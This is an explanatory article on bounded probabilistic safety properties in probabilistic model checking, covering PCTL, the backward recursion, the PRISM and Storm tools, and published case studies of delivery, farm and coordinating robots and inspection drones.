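# Bounded probabilistic safety properties in model-checking studies of robots and autonomous vehicles

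## What is a bounded probabilistic safety property, and how is it computed?

A bounded probabilistic safety property requires that the probability of a specified bad event happening within a specified period be no higher than a specified limit. For example, the owner of a robot that delivers parcels inside an office building might require that the probability of it hitting anyone during a trip be at most 1.5%. The collision is the bad event, the trip is the period, or horizon, and 1.5% is the probability bound. In probabilistic model checking, a computer calculates the collision probability from a mathematical description of how the robot moves and what can go wrong, then compares it with the bound.

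People who want provable safety for AI systems look at model-checking studies because proposals for guaranteed-safe AI also rely on a verifier to show that a system meets a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of its surroundings. Researchers have already written such specifications, with specific numbers, for robots and automated vehicles.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) date the earliest work on the technique to the 1980s, when researchers aimed to establish that randomised algorithms were correct. In robotics, they see a more recent shift from checking a finished design towards generating a controller that meets a specification from the start. Checking a design and generating a controller both need the same few definitions.

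### States, steps and choices

A state is a snapshot of all the model's variables, such as the robot's position, its battery level and the location of the nearest pedestrian. A step is a move from one state to the next. In a Markov chain, each state has a fixed probability of moving to each possible next state, and these probabilities add up to one.

The next state depends only on the present one, so the state must include anything from the past that affects later behavior. If a robot's brakes weaken with use, the model needs a variable for brake wear. Otherwise, worn brakes will behave the same as new ones in the model.

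Kwiatkowska and Parker note in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* that a discrete-time Markov chain counts transitions and has no notion of real time. The modeller must therefore specify what a step represents, such as a tenth of a second or travel along a whole corridor, before "within 50 steps" has a practical meaning. Continuous-time Markov chains give each event a random, exponentially distributed delay, so the horizon can be set in seconds or hours.

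A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with choices added. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. According to *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a 2011 tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a choice can represent a decision by the controller, the behaviour of an environment whose probabilities are unknown, or a part of the design that the modeller has left open.

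A policy is a rule for choosing an action wherever the MDP leaves the choice open. The rule can depend on the whole history so far and can be randomized. With a fixed policy, the MDP behaves as a Markov chain and the bad event has a single probability. If no policy is fixed, the event has only a lowest and a highest probability over all possible policies.

PRISM, one of the two main model-checking tools, has a tutorial called *Robot navigation* in which a robot moves on a grid three squares wide and two deep. From the robot's starting corner, the controller can choose east or south, but the result of each move is random. Going east takes the robot into a hazard with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it where it was. Going south takes it to the square below with probability 0.5, to the bottom middle square with probability 0.4, and into the hazard with probability 0.1.

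### Writing the property down

Most of these properties are written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which dates from the mid-1990s. PCTL's central operator, P, is written with a probability bound and a path description in square brackets. For finite horizons, the most important path description is the bounded until, written "A U≤k B". It is true of a path if B becomes true within k steps and A holds at every step before that.

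If A is simply "true", what remains is "B happens within k steps", written F≤k B. The delivery robot's requirement over 50 steps is then

P≤0.015 [ F≤50 collision ].

Equivalently, the robot must avoid collisions for 50 steps with a probability of at least 0.985.

Robotics papers often use the until operator in a form where B is a success. In the grid example, "¬hazard U≤10 goal" means that the robot reaches its goal within 10 steps and avoids the hazard on the way. The bound is then a minimum probability instead of a maximum. A robot can fail to meet this target by entering the hazard or merely by being slow. A success probability of 0.9 guarantees that the chance of hitting the hazard before the goal is at most 0.1. A success probability of 0.6 only limits that chance to 0.4, so the robot could be dangerous or merely slow.

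PCTL as first defined yields only true or false. PRISM's developers added a form without a bound, written P=?, which returns the probability itself. This form is a query, whereas a formula with a bound is a requirement. A model checker has to compute the probability to test the bound, so, as Forejt and colleagues observe, a query takes no more computation than a requirement. Someone who reports only queries has measured a risk but has not said how much of it is acceptable.

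*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example requirement that the grid robot reach its goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8. In a different paper, Kwiatkowska and Parker give the requirement that an airbag's maximum probability of failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds be at most 10⁻⁶. The airbag requirement has all the parts of a bounded safety property, and its horizon is in clock time.

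The airbag example uses the word "maximum" because its model is an MDP, and a PCTL requirement holds in an MDP only if it holds under every policy. To test "at most p", the model checker therefore computes the highest probability that any policy produces, and to test "at least p" it computes the lowest. Requiring the property to hold under every policy is right when the choices represent an unknown environment, because the guarantee then covers the environment's worst possible behavior. When the choices belong to the robot's own controller, it is usually more useful to ask whether some policy keeps the risk under p, which the model checker can answer by computing the lowest risk. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the first task verification and the second strategy synthesis. A published "collision probability" for an MDP is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is the maximum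 or the minimum over policies.

### The recursion

The computation works backwards from the end of the horizon, using xₖ(s), the probability that the bad event happens within k steps when starting from state s.

With no steps left, the answer is obvious: x₀(s) is 1 if s is a bad state and 0 if it is not.

With k steps left, a bad state keeps the value 1, since the event has already happened. For any other state the robot takes one step, lands in some successor s′, and has k−1 steps remaining. So

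xₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all successors. It is an average of the values from the previous round, weighted by how likely each successor is.

In an MDP every action gives its own weighted sum. The model checker takes the largest of them to find the worst case, or the smallest to find the best case:

xₖ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′).

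For the formula "A until B", states where B holds have the value 1. States where neither A nor B holds also have a fixed value, 0, because a path that enters one of them has already failed.

The procedure stops after exactly k rounds, and its result is exact for the model apart from rounding error. Each round goes through the transitions once, so doubling the horizon doubles the computation.

A property with no step limit is harder to compute because there is no final round, and the values only approach the true answer. One option is to drop the index k and solve the resulting equations directly, or to solve a linear program for an MDP. This gives exact answers but scales poorly to large models. The usual alternative, value iteration, repeats the rounds until no value changes by more than a small tolerance. Forejt and colleagues stress that this stopping test does not guarantee an answer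 within the tolerance. In their four-state example, with a tolerance of 0.001, the procedure stops after 23 rounds at 0.74849, although the true value is 0.75. Value iteration can also take a long time. One of their benchmark models, with 166,016 states, needed 70,681 rounds.

### The delivery robot by hand

Suppose that in each step a robot in transit collides with someone with probability 0.002, arrives with probability 0.1, and otherwise continues, with probability 0.898. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic visible. The model has three states. "Collided" always has the value 1. "Arrived" always has the value 0, because a parked robot hits nobody. That leaves "in transit", where

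xₖ = 0.002 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 + 0.898 · xₖ₋₁.

Starting from x₀ = 0, the first round gives 0.002. The second gives 0.002 + 0.898 · 0.002 = 0.003796, and the third gives about 0.0054. Each round adds a slightly smaller amount, since the robot is less and less likely to be still on the road. The amounts form a geometric series, whose sum is

xₖ = 0.002 · (1 − 0.898ᵏ) / 0.102.

After 10 steps the collision probability is about 0.0129, and after 50 it is about 0.0195. With no step limit, the recursion becomes x = 0.002 + 0.898x, so x = 0.002/0.102, or about 0.0196.

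The owner's bound was 0.015, so the robot meets the requirement at a horizon of 10 steps but violates it at 50. The result changes between step 13 (0.0148) and step 14 (0.0153). The robot's behavior is the same at every horizon, but about a third of trips are still under way after 10 steps, and the 10-step figure leaves out whatever happens on them later. A requirement therefore has to state the horizon as well as the probability bound before anyone can check it.

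A patrol robot with no destination keeps moving until it collides. If it has the same collision probability of 0.002 in each step, its probability of colliding within k steps is 1 − 0.998ᵏ.

| Horizon in steps | Delivery robot | Robot that never stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.0129 | 0.0198 |
| 50 | 0.0195 | 0.0953 |
| 1,000 | 0.0196 | 0.8649 |
| No limit | 0.0196 | 1 |

An unlimited horizon suits the delivery robot because the trip ends by itself, so "ever" just means "before arrival". It is useless for the patrol robot, which runs indefinitely. If the risk per step never falls below some fixed positive number, such a system will eventually have an accident, so every bound below 1 on the probability of an accident fails. A meaningful limit for such a system must have a finite horizon or be stated as a rate, which is much the same thing.

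### When the best action depends on the time left

Choices add a complication that matters for anyone who uses these numbers to design a controller. In the grid example, PRISM poses the query

Pmax=? [ !"hazard" U<=k "goal2" ],

where "goal2" marks two of the six squares: the one below the start and the one in the far top corner. The recursion is short enough to do on paper. With one step allowed, the best the robot can achieve is 0.5, by going south. With two steps it is 0.74, with three 0.86, and with no limit 0.9. The missing 0.1 is the chance of slipping into the hazard on the way south, and no policy avoids it.

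The optimal policy can change with k. Suppose the robot is in the bottom middle square. Going west reaches a goal square in one step with probability 0.6. Going east leads to the bottom right corner, where a move north succeeds with probability 0.9. With one step left, the robot should go west. With two steps left, it should go east, because trying west twice gives 0.84 and going east and then north gives 0.9. For an unlimited horizon, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but for a bounded horizon, the policy may also have to depend on the number of steps left.

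This can make a robot less safe, because a horizon shorter than the task can reward a controller for postponing risk. Suppose the delivery robot has a second action, creeping, with a collision probability of 0.0005 per step and an arrival probability of 0.02. Creeping is four times safer per step, but the robot spends so much longer among people that its collision probability over a whole trip is 0.0244, against 0.0196 at normal speed. Over 50 steps, however, the probability is 0.0157 for creeping and 0.0195 for normal speed. A controller that minimises collisions within 50 steps will therefore creep all the way, and its collision probability is lower mainly because 35% of its trips are unfinished after 50 steps. The recursion selects normal speed only when 69 or more steps remain.

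### PRISM and Storm

Nobody does this by hand for a model of realistic size. The two main tools are PRISM, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker developed with colleagues, and Storm, whose developers released it as open source in 2017. In PRISM's language, the delivery robot takes a few lines:

```
dtmc
module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 in transit, 1 collided, 2 arrived
  [] s=0 -> 0.002:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2) + 0.898:(s'=0);
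  [] s>0 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "collision" = s=1;
```

The first line declares a discrete-time Markov chain. The line that begins with s=0 lists the three things that can happen in transit, and the next line keeps the robot where it is once it has collided or arrived. The user then adds a property, which can be a query or a requirement. The query `P=? [ F<=50 "collision" ]` returns about 0.0195, and the requirement `P<=0.015 [ F<=50 "collision" ]` returns false. For an MDP, the tool can also produce the policy that attains the maximum or minimum probability. The computer can also run out of time or memory before it returns a result.

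Storm accepts models in PRISM's language too, and its users write properties in PRISM's notation. It also reads JANI, a format designed for exchanging models between tools. The way users build models in Python has changed most. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) builds its running example with Stormvogel, a Python library. The user writes ordinary functions that list the actions available in a state, the possible successors with their probabilities, and the labels. The library then explores every reachable state and assembles the MDP.

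Their example is a children's board game in which players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The full game has about 22,500 states, and Storm computes a maximum winning probability of 0.6314. They also compute the probability of winning within a given number of rounds, for every limit from 0 to 40. Each round takes more than one step in the model, because throwing the die and acting on the result are separate transitions. Storm can still limit the number of rounds, because the user can attach a counter to chosen actions and place the limit on that counter. A roboticist could use the same method to limit metres driven or battery charge used, which often fits the requirement better than a limit on transitions.

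The tutorial also shows that a solver's precision setting can change the result for an unlimited property. With Storm's default precision of 10⁻⁶, three algorithms agree on the winning probability to six decimal places. When Volk and colleagues loosen the precision to 0.1, the computed probability drops from 0.6314 to 0.5815.

The tools differ mostly in what they support and how convenient they are to use. PRISM has a graphical interface with a simulator for stepping through a model, and a related tool, PRISM-games, handles systems in which several players have conflicting aims. Storm is fast and easy to build into Python programs, including programs for interval MDPs, whose transition probabilities the modeller knows only to within a range. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, reported that Storm solved more problems than its rivals in a 2019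 comparison and was generally faster. They also listed features it then lacked, including support for games and for linear temporal logic, a language for more elaborate conditions on paths. That list is six years old and may be out of date. None of the gaps affects a bounded property of a Markov chain or an MDP, for which both tools compute the same quantity.

The main alternative to either tool is Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times and counting the collisions. Kwiatkowska and Parker regard exhaustiveness as the main advantage of model checking over simulation, because the computed probability accounts for every possible path. For the delivery robot, ten thousand simulated trips would estimate the 10-step collision probability of 0.0129 with a standard error of about 0.0011, so the bound of 0.015 would be less than two standard errors away. For an airbag with a bound of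 10⁻⁶, ten thousand runs would almost certainly contain no failures.

Simulation never has to store the whole state space, so it can handle models too large for exhaustive analysis. Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider it particularly well suited to Markov chains with a finite horizon, the simplest setting for a bounded safety property. It is less suited to MDPs, because the analyst has to fix a policy before the first run and is often trying to find the worst policy.

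## What have studies of ground robots computed?

*Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*, a 2004 paper by Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, introduced the small grid-world robot example on PRISM's website. The paper timed exhaustive calculation against simulation on this example and on three systems from the literature.

### A robot and a janitor

The robot crosses a square grid from the bottom left corner to the top right, first along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand edge. A janitor wanders about at random, and the robot has to wait if the janitor is standing in the square it needs next. Now and then the robot also stops to signal to a base station. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain in which a move takes one time unit on average when nothing is in the way. PRISM's *Grid World Robot* gives the requirement as

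P≥0.9 [ (P≥0.5 [ true U≤7 communicate ]) U≤100 goal ].

The inner part is true in any state where the robot has at least an even chance of communicating within the next 7 time units. The whole formula requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches its goal within 100 time units and passes only through such states on the way. The robot could satisfy the formula and still complete a trip without sending a signal, because the formula requires only a good chance of communicating soon at each moment along the way.

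Younes and colleagues give no reason for 7 or for 0.5. They say they introduced the example to illustrate nested probability operators, and the 7 appears only in the caption of a graph of running times. It may come from the published model, in which a robot that is not already sending starts a signal at a rate of 0.1 per time unit. If "communicate" means sending, the chance of it within t time units is 1 − e^(−0.1t), which is 0.451 for t = 6 and 0.503 for t = 7. Seven is therefore the smallest whole number for which the inner requirement holds. The requirement then holds in every state, so it has no effect on the result.

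The horizon of 100 is also unexplained, and it stays the same as the grid grows from 2 to 128 squares a side. On the largest grid the robot needs 254 moves, so it has practically no chance of arriving in time and the requirement fails. PRISM's page doesn't mention the failure because its results are running times. Checking the largest model, which has 8.3 million states, took 1,677 seconds by calculation alone and about 355 seconds by a mixed method that calculates the inner probability and simulates the outer one.

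### Delivering water before a deadline

In *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots Under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* (2017), Lacerda, Parker and Hawes expressed the deadline in seconds. Their simulated robot works in a care home with 21 locations. Its main task is to visit three staff offices, ask whether the person there wants water, fetch a bottle for anyone who does, and finish with empty hands. In its spare time it can entertain people in four rooms or offices, earning 10 points for the first visit to each. Lacerda and colleagues tried three sets of four locations, two of which include offices from the main task.

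Lacerda and colleagues use a timed MDP, in which each action has probability distributions over its outcome and its duration. Travelling between the central area and the kitchen takes 15 seconds with probability 0.8 and 90 seconds with probability 0.2, because the area is sometimes crowded. The average is 30 seconds, but no trip in the model takes 30 seconds, which is a good reason not to plan with averages when there is a deadline. Lacerda and colleagues wrote these distributions by hand and suggest that a deployed robot could learn them from its own records.

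The robot has two aims that compete for its time: a high probability of finishing the water round before the deadline, and a high expected score from entertaining people. PRISM computes the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one aim without doing worse on the other. The most punctual policy, at one end of the front, ignores entertainment as long as there is any chance of being late. Lacerda and colleagues chose policies with slightly less than the maximum probability of finishing on time, because these have a much higher expected score.

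How far below is not quite clear. Their text describes policies that achieve 99% of the maximum probability of finishing on time, but the formula behind their results requires a probability of at least 0.99. The two requirements agree only if the best policy is almost certain to finish on time. If the best policy met the deadline 80% of the time, a policy that met it 79.2% of the time would satisfy the first requirement, but no policy could satisfy the second.

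Time-bounded guarantees take a lot of computation because the state must include the elapsed time. With deadlines of 1,200 to 1,800 seconds, the full model had between 9.8 and 21.4 million states. To shrink it, Lacerda and colleagues first solved the problem without a clock, minimizing the expected completion time and maximizing the score. They then deleted every action that none of the resulting policies used and added the clock to what was left. The reduced model had between about 112,000 and 725,000 states, and the computing time fell from over an hour to between 14 and 36 minutes.

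The reduced model achieved between 73% and 99.6% of the best possible entertainment score, doing worst when the deadline was tight and the rooms to entertain were far from the offices. The reduction does not weaken the guarantee, since PRISM still computes the exact probability of finishing on time for whichever policy it selects. The model does not include collisions, and its worst outcome is that someone waits too long for a drink.

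### Two robots crossing paths

An example that PRISM's developers created for PRISM-games does include collisions. Two robots start in opposite corners of a grid l squares wide, and each tries to reach the other's starting corner. They move at the same time, straight or diagonally. With probability q, an obstacle deflects a robot into a neighboring direction. The robots crash if they land in the same square. The model is a concurrent stochastic game, which is like an MDP with two decision-makers that choose simultaneously.

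PRISM's *Robot Coordination* poses the step-bounded query as

⟨⟨robot1⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ ¬crash U≤k goal1 ].

This property gives the highest probability with which the first robot can guarantee reaching its goal within k steps without a crash, whatever the second robot does. It sets no bound on this probability, and k can be varied.

A larger grid is safer against such an opponent because it leaves more room to dodge. With q = 0.25 and no step limit, *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) gives success probabilities of 0.9116, 0.9392 and 0.9581 for grids 5, 10 and 20 squares wide. When each robot pursues only its own goal, the robots can coordinate, and both succeed with probability 1 on grids at least 4 squares wide. The computed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither robot could do better by changing only its own strategy.

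The shortest route is the diagonal, which takes l − 1 moves, so a robot cannot succeed within a limit of k steps if k is smaller than that. When k = l − 1, both robots must take the diagonal. They then meet in the middle if the grid's width is odd, but swap places without sharing a square if it is even. PRISM's developers plot the resulting probabilities without listing them, but the smallest cases are easy to work out. On a 3 × 3 grid with q = 0.25, each robot reaches the center on its first move with probability 0.75, so they crash there with probability 0.5625. A robot succeeds only if it reaches the center, the other misses it, and its own second move also goes straight, which gives 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.14. On a 4 × 4 grid, where k is 3, the probability is 0.75³, or about 0.42.

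When the robots are allowed a few more steps on an odd grid, their chances of success are no longer equal. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018), which introduced the case with q = 0.1, explains that it is then better overall for one robot to keep to the diagonal while the other goes around. The robot on the longer route is more likely to run out of steps. Given enough time, the robots can avoid each other altogether.

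On the 3 × 3 grid, most of the danger comes from the deadline. With more time, the two robots would avoid each other, but with only two steps they collide more often than not. The short horizon makes them take excessive risks because they have to arrive before it ends. It had the opposite effect on the delivery robot in the previous section, making it too cautious, because that robot only had to avoid collisions until the horizon ended.

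### A farm robot that can injure people

Growers use ultraviolet light (UV-C) to control powdery mildew on strawberries, and robots can apply it at night. The light can also injure people's eyes and skin. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) computes the probability of such an injury. The conference version of the paper dates from 2023, so its assumptions about sensors date from then or earlier.

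The study starts from a list of hazards that engineers had drawn up for the same kind of robot. In one hazard, coded F-G5, a worker approaches from the side while the robot is at the end of a row. The robot doesn't detect the worker until they are less than 3.6 meters away, and so turns off its lamp too late. A risk matrix combines each hazard's severity and likelihood, and F-G5 is a high risk because it is rated "critical" and "probable". Because Adam and colleagues cannot make the light less harmful, they try to lower the probability of such an encounter.

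They drew the model in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software that Ye, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic modelling and verification using RoboChart and PRISM*, extended with probabilities and an automatic translation into PRISM. It consists of three state machines that advance together on the ticks of a clock:

- The human is out of range, in a green zone more than 7 meters from the robot, in a yellow zone between 3 and 7 meters, or in a red zone within 3 meters. How readily a person comes closer depends on awareness. Someone determined to reach the robot always does, while an aware person enters the green, yellow and red zones with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3.
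- The robot moves along a row, crosses between rows, or pauses because it has detected someone. It spends about ten times as long in the rows as between them.
- The detection system sees nobody, a person in the green zone, or a person in the yellow zone. A high-performance detector succeeds with probability 0.99 in both zones, and a normal one with 0.4 in green and 0.7 in yellow. A broken or missing detector never succeeds.

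Together they form a discrete-time Markov chain, and the injury query is

P=? [ F (human in red zone ∧ robot between rows ∧ ticks = t) ].

A second property confirms that the model cannot deadlock, meaning that it never reaches a state with no way out.

The probability of injury was above 0.1 with no working detector and above 0.01 with a normal one. A high-performance detector reduced the risk by a factor of 100 compared with having none. Engineers use IEC 61508, a cross-industry standard for functional safety, to grade protective systems by safety integrity level. Adam and colleagues equate the normal detector's tenfold reduction with level 1 and the hundredfold reduction with level 2. Greater human awareness also lowered the probability of injury, but they judged that it was still unacceptable.

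These figures depend heavily on the inputs. Adam and colleagues assumed the detection rates, and one could predict without model checking that a detector missing 1% of people would cut the risk by a factor of about 100. The model is more useful for showing how detection and human behavior combine.

The query also gives only the probability that a dangerous encounter is under way at tick t, because it specifies "ticks = t". This is narrower than the chance of an injury during a shift, and it leaves out encounters that ended before t. A bounded safety property would need "ticks ≤ t", and its probability could only be the same or higher. Adam and colleagues do not say how many seconds a tick lasts.

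Studies differ on how close a person must come to be counted as injured. Adam and colleagues count an injury when someone comes within 3 meters. *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots* (Guevara, Khalid and colleagues, 2024), which also uses PRISM to study UV-C treatment, requires people to stay at least 7 meters away to avoid harm to skin or eyes. With that distance, everyone in the yellow zone would also count as injured, and the probabilities of injury would rise. Adam and colleagues mainly emphasize a better detector, while Guevara and colleagues found that in some scenarios a robot with robust human detection can still harm people who have not had proper training.

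Adam and colleagues give no numerical probability bound, writing only that the maximum tolerable probability must be "sufficiently low". A later paper by members of the same team, *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025), extends the approach into a workflow that runs from hazard analysis to checks while the robot is operating.

### Covering the floor before the battery runs out

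The farm model was small enough for PRISM to check exhaustively, but this quickly becomes impossible with larger models. One example is *Random Walker*, a RoboChart model from RoboStar, the University of York group behind RoboChart. In it, a robot covers a rectangular area by moving at random, as it might to vacuum a floor, search a building for survivors or detect explosives. The model is used to calculate the probability that the robot visits every square before its battery runs out.

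PRISM computed a probability of 0.9746 for a 4 × 4 grid and a robot with enough charge for 100 moves. The query has no explicit time limit, but the battery limits the number of moves. The model has almost 41 million states because it records which squares the robot has visited and how many moves it has made. PRISM took 23 minutes to build the model and 8.7 hours to check it.

RoboStar then switched to simulation, limiting the query to 10,000 transitions and running 1,000 random walks. This took 30 seconds and gave an estimate of 0.974. The close agreement is partly luck, since an estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.005. Repeating the simulation for different batteries showed that the robot needs about 130 moves for a 99% chance of covering the whole floor. On a 6 × 6 grid, it needs around 400. For a 30 × 30 grid, which represents a floor of 100 square meters, exact checking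 was impossible, and simulation suggested a battery that lasts about 30,000 moves. Each battery size took about 250 minutes to simulate.

The limit of 10,000 transitions only stops the simulation from running too long and is not a requirement on the robot. Each move takes several transitions in the model, so on larger grids a simulated walk can reach the limit while the robot still has charge left. This makes full coverage look less likely than it is. Results on the 10 × 10 grid changed when RoboStar raised the limit to 50,000, and for the 30 × 30 grid they used limits of 200,000 and 1,000,000.

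### Harm to people and failure at a task

| Study | Event | Horizon | Probability bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younes and colleagues | Robot reaches goal, with communication likely throughout | 100 time units (7 for communication) | At least 0.9 (0.5 for communication) | Running times only |
| Lacerda and colleagues | Robot finishes water round | 1,200 to 1,800 seconds | 0.99, or 99% of the maximum | 73% to 99.6% of the best score |
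| *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* | Robot reaches goal without a crash | k steps, or none | None | 0.91 to 0.96 against an opponent, with no step limit |
| Adam and colleagues | Person comes within 3 meters of UV-C robot between rows | At tick t | None | Above 0.1 with no detector, above 0.01 with a normal one |
| RoboStar | Robot visits every square | 100 moves | None | 0.9746 |

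All the probability bounds in the table are minimum probabilities of completing a task. When a task fails, a robot arrives late, loses contact with its base station or leaves someone without water. The coordination case also includes crashes, but only between robots, and its query does not distinguish a crash from a late arrival.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a PRISM model of a radiation-inspection robot has separate end states for entering a forbidden zone and for aborting on low battery. An analyst can therefore set a stricter probability bound on entering the zone, which is dangerous, than on aborting, which is only inconvenient.

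Of these studies, only the two on farm robots compute the probability of injuring a person. Guevara and colleagues use their probabilities to compare how much different failures of a safety system matter, and Adam and colleagues use theirs to compare detectors. A grower could learn from Adam and colleagues that the better detector is worth having, but not whether a robot with it is safe enough to use.

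## What have studies of drones and other unmanned craft computed?

A ground robot that runs low on charge can stop where it is, but a drone has to land first. Models of drones therefore tend to track the battery and the clock as well as the craft's position, which makes them large. The main example here is a model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, which researchers at the universities of Glasgow and Sheffield based on a small indoor flight laboratory.

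### Searching a laboratory for objects

The drone takes off, checks its systems and searches the floor for objects. When it finds one, it picks it up, carries it to a deposit site and resumes the search. It may drop the object on the way, return to base to recharge, or make an emergency landing after an internal fault. The mission succeeds if the drone finds and deposits every object within a time limit.

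Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, analyzed this mission with three objects and a limit of 900 seconds. Their model had 116,191,709 states. PRISM built it in about 8 minutes and needed between 5 and 14 minutes to check each property, whereas simulating 10,000 missions would have taken over two weeks. The results were:

| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
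|---|---|---|
| All objects deposited in time | 0.6787 | 0.7610 |
| Search finished with an object missing | 0.1808 | 0.2617 |
| Emergency landing | 0.0552 | 0.0628 |
| Out of time | Negligible | Negligible |

Each outcome has two values because of rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues measured how long actions take in small simulations and got fractions of a second, but their PRISM model stores time as a whole number. So they included two versions of an action, one with its duration rounded down and one rounded up, and left the choice between them open. This makes the model an MDP, for which PRISM computes a minimum and a maximum over all policies. Here a policy only chooses how to round, and the drone's controller is the same under every policy, so the higher success probability does not come from better flying.

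Hoffmann and colleagues set no probability bound on any of these outcomes. Most failed missions are harmless, because the drone has only overlooked an object. The emergency landing is the only outcome in the table that resembles an accident, and it is a precaution. After a rotor fails, the controller switches off the opposite one and tries to land gently using the other two.

### Comparison with 2,000 simulated missions

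In the companion paper *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle*, Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016) built a detailed simulation of the same drone, including its flight dynamics and camera. They ran 2,000 missions with two objects and compared the results with those of a PRISM model of the same task.

| Quantity | PRISM | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.661 to 0.891 | 0.8750 |
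| Probability of an actuator (rotor) fault | 0.018 to 0.041 | 0.0335 |
| Average mission time in seconds | 101.3 to 223.7 | 137.2 |

All three simulated values lie within PRISM's ranges, but the ranges are wide. Ireland and colleagues suggest that rounding is partly responsible. Grasping an object takes 0.01 seconds in the simulation, and PRISM has to treat this as either 0 seconds or 1 second, which is a hundred times too long. If grasping takes 0 seconds, the drone can repeat some actions without the clock advancing, which a real drone could not do. An action that takes no time also uses no charge and carries no risk of a fault.

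The comparison is a fairly weak test of the PRISM model, because any simulated success rate between about 66% and 89% would have passed. The two models are also not independent. The action times in PRISM come from smaller versions of the same simulation, so a mistake in the simulation could affect both results. Ireland and colleagues list several simplifications: a carried object does not change how the drone flies, nothing disturbs the drone in the air, and the controller detects every fault instantly. They were preparing laboratory flights at the time, but the paper does not compare either model with a real drone.

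The simulation also revealed a problem with how the drone judges success. The drone ignores anything near the deposit site to avoid collecting the same object twice. If an object starts there, the drone never counts it, searches the rest of the floor in vain and returns to base as if it had failed. In total, 12.5% of missions failed. Actuator faults account for 3.35 percentage points of that figure, and objects that the drone ignored or could not see account for the rest.

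The property that Ireland and colleagues checked contains no time limit:

Pmin=? [ F "MissionSuccessful" ]

The horizon is in the model instead, where each action has a condition such as `t+dt<Miss`, where t is the time elapsed, dt is the duration of the action and Miss is the time limit. The drone can take an action only if enough time is left for it.

A clock variable lets the modeller state the limit in seconds. A limit on the number of transitions would not correspond to any fixed time, because some transitions in the model take one second and others take many. However, anyone who reads only the formula will think that the property has no time limit.

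### Letting PRISM choose what the drone does

*Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM* (Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2018) used the Glasgow model to generate controllers. In the original model, the drone returns to base when its battery falls to a set level. Giaquinta and colleagues instead used PRISM to compute when the drone should recharge to minimize the expected mission time. The resulting policies recharge when the drone happens to be close to base.

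Across six layouts of the base, deposit site and two objects, this cut the expected mission time by 39–60%. It also raised the probability of success from 0.948–0.962 to 0.970–0.987, roughly halving the probability of failure. A shorter mission leaves less time for a fault to occur, so failures became less likely even though PRISM was not set up to reduce them.

A real drone would probably gain less, because PRISM computed a separate policy for each layout, with the objects in fixed positions, so the policy could time recharging to suit objects that the drone had not yet found. When Giaquinta and colleagues later let PRISM choose the search path as well, fixed positions would have made the problem trivial, since the drone would fly straight to the objects. They hid the objects by giving each unexplored square an equal chance of containing one.

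To generate controllers, they also had to remove the open choices that represented uncertain action times. If one MDP had contained both these and the choices of action, PRISM would have picked the most favorable action times along with the best actions. A stochastic game can separate the two kinds of choice, but the software for solving such games could not handle models of this size at the time.

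Hiding the objects made the model grow quickly, because it has to record which squares the drone has explored. The table gives the number of states when there is one object to find.

| Grid | One drone | Two drones | Two drones, with the option to wait at base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 403,298 | 15,555,103 | 38,165,612 |
| 5 × 4 | 5,332,892 | 293,118,691 | 691,136,157 |
| 6 × 4 | 64,541,199 | Not reported | Not reported |

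Adding four squares to the grid makes the one-drone model 12 or 13 times larger, partly because Giaquinta and colleagues also gave the drone a bigger battery on bigger grids. PRISM needed about four hours to solve the largest model, in which two drones search just 20 squares. Giaquinta and colleagues concluded that real applications would need more abstract models. One of their ideas was to divide a large area into identical regions and reuse the same controller in each.

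Their policies minimize the expected mission time, with no deadline. *Verifiable Mission Planning For Space Operations* (2025), a more recent paper on spacecraft, uses MDPs with a fixed number of time steps. It lets the policy change between steps because the best policy for a finite horizon may depend on the time step.

### Running out of charge over a wind farm

*Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* (Zhao, Osborne and colleagues, 2019) models a drone that inspects 36 offshore wind turbines from a base in the middle. Each inspection takes about 15 minutes, and the drone has to recharge dozens of times to finish the job. Before each action, it predicts how much charge it will have left after the next inspection, and it returns to base if that is below a set reserve.

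The property is P=? [ F (s=7) ], where state 7 means that the drone has inspected every turbine. An empty battery is the only failure in the model. The uncertainty comes from the wind, which can change between low and high before each action and affects how much power the drone uses.

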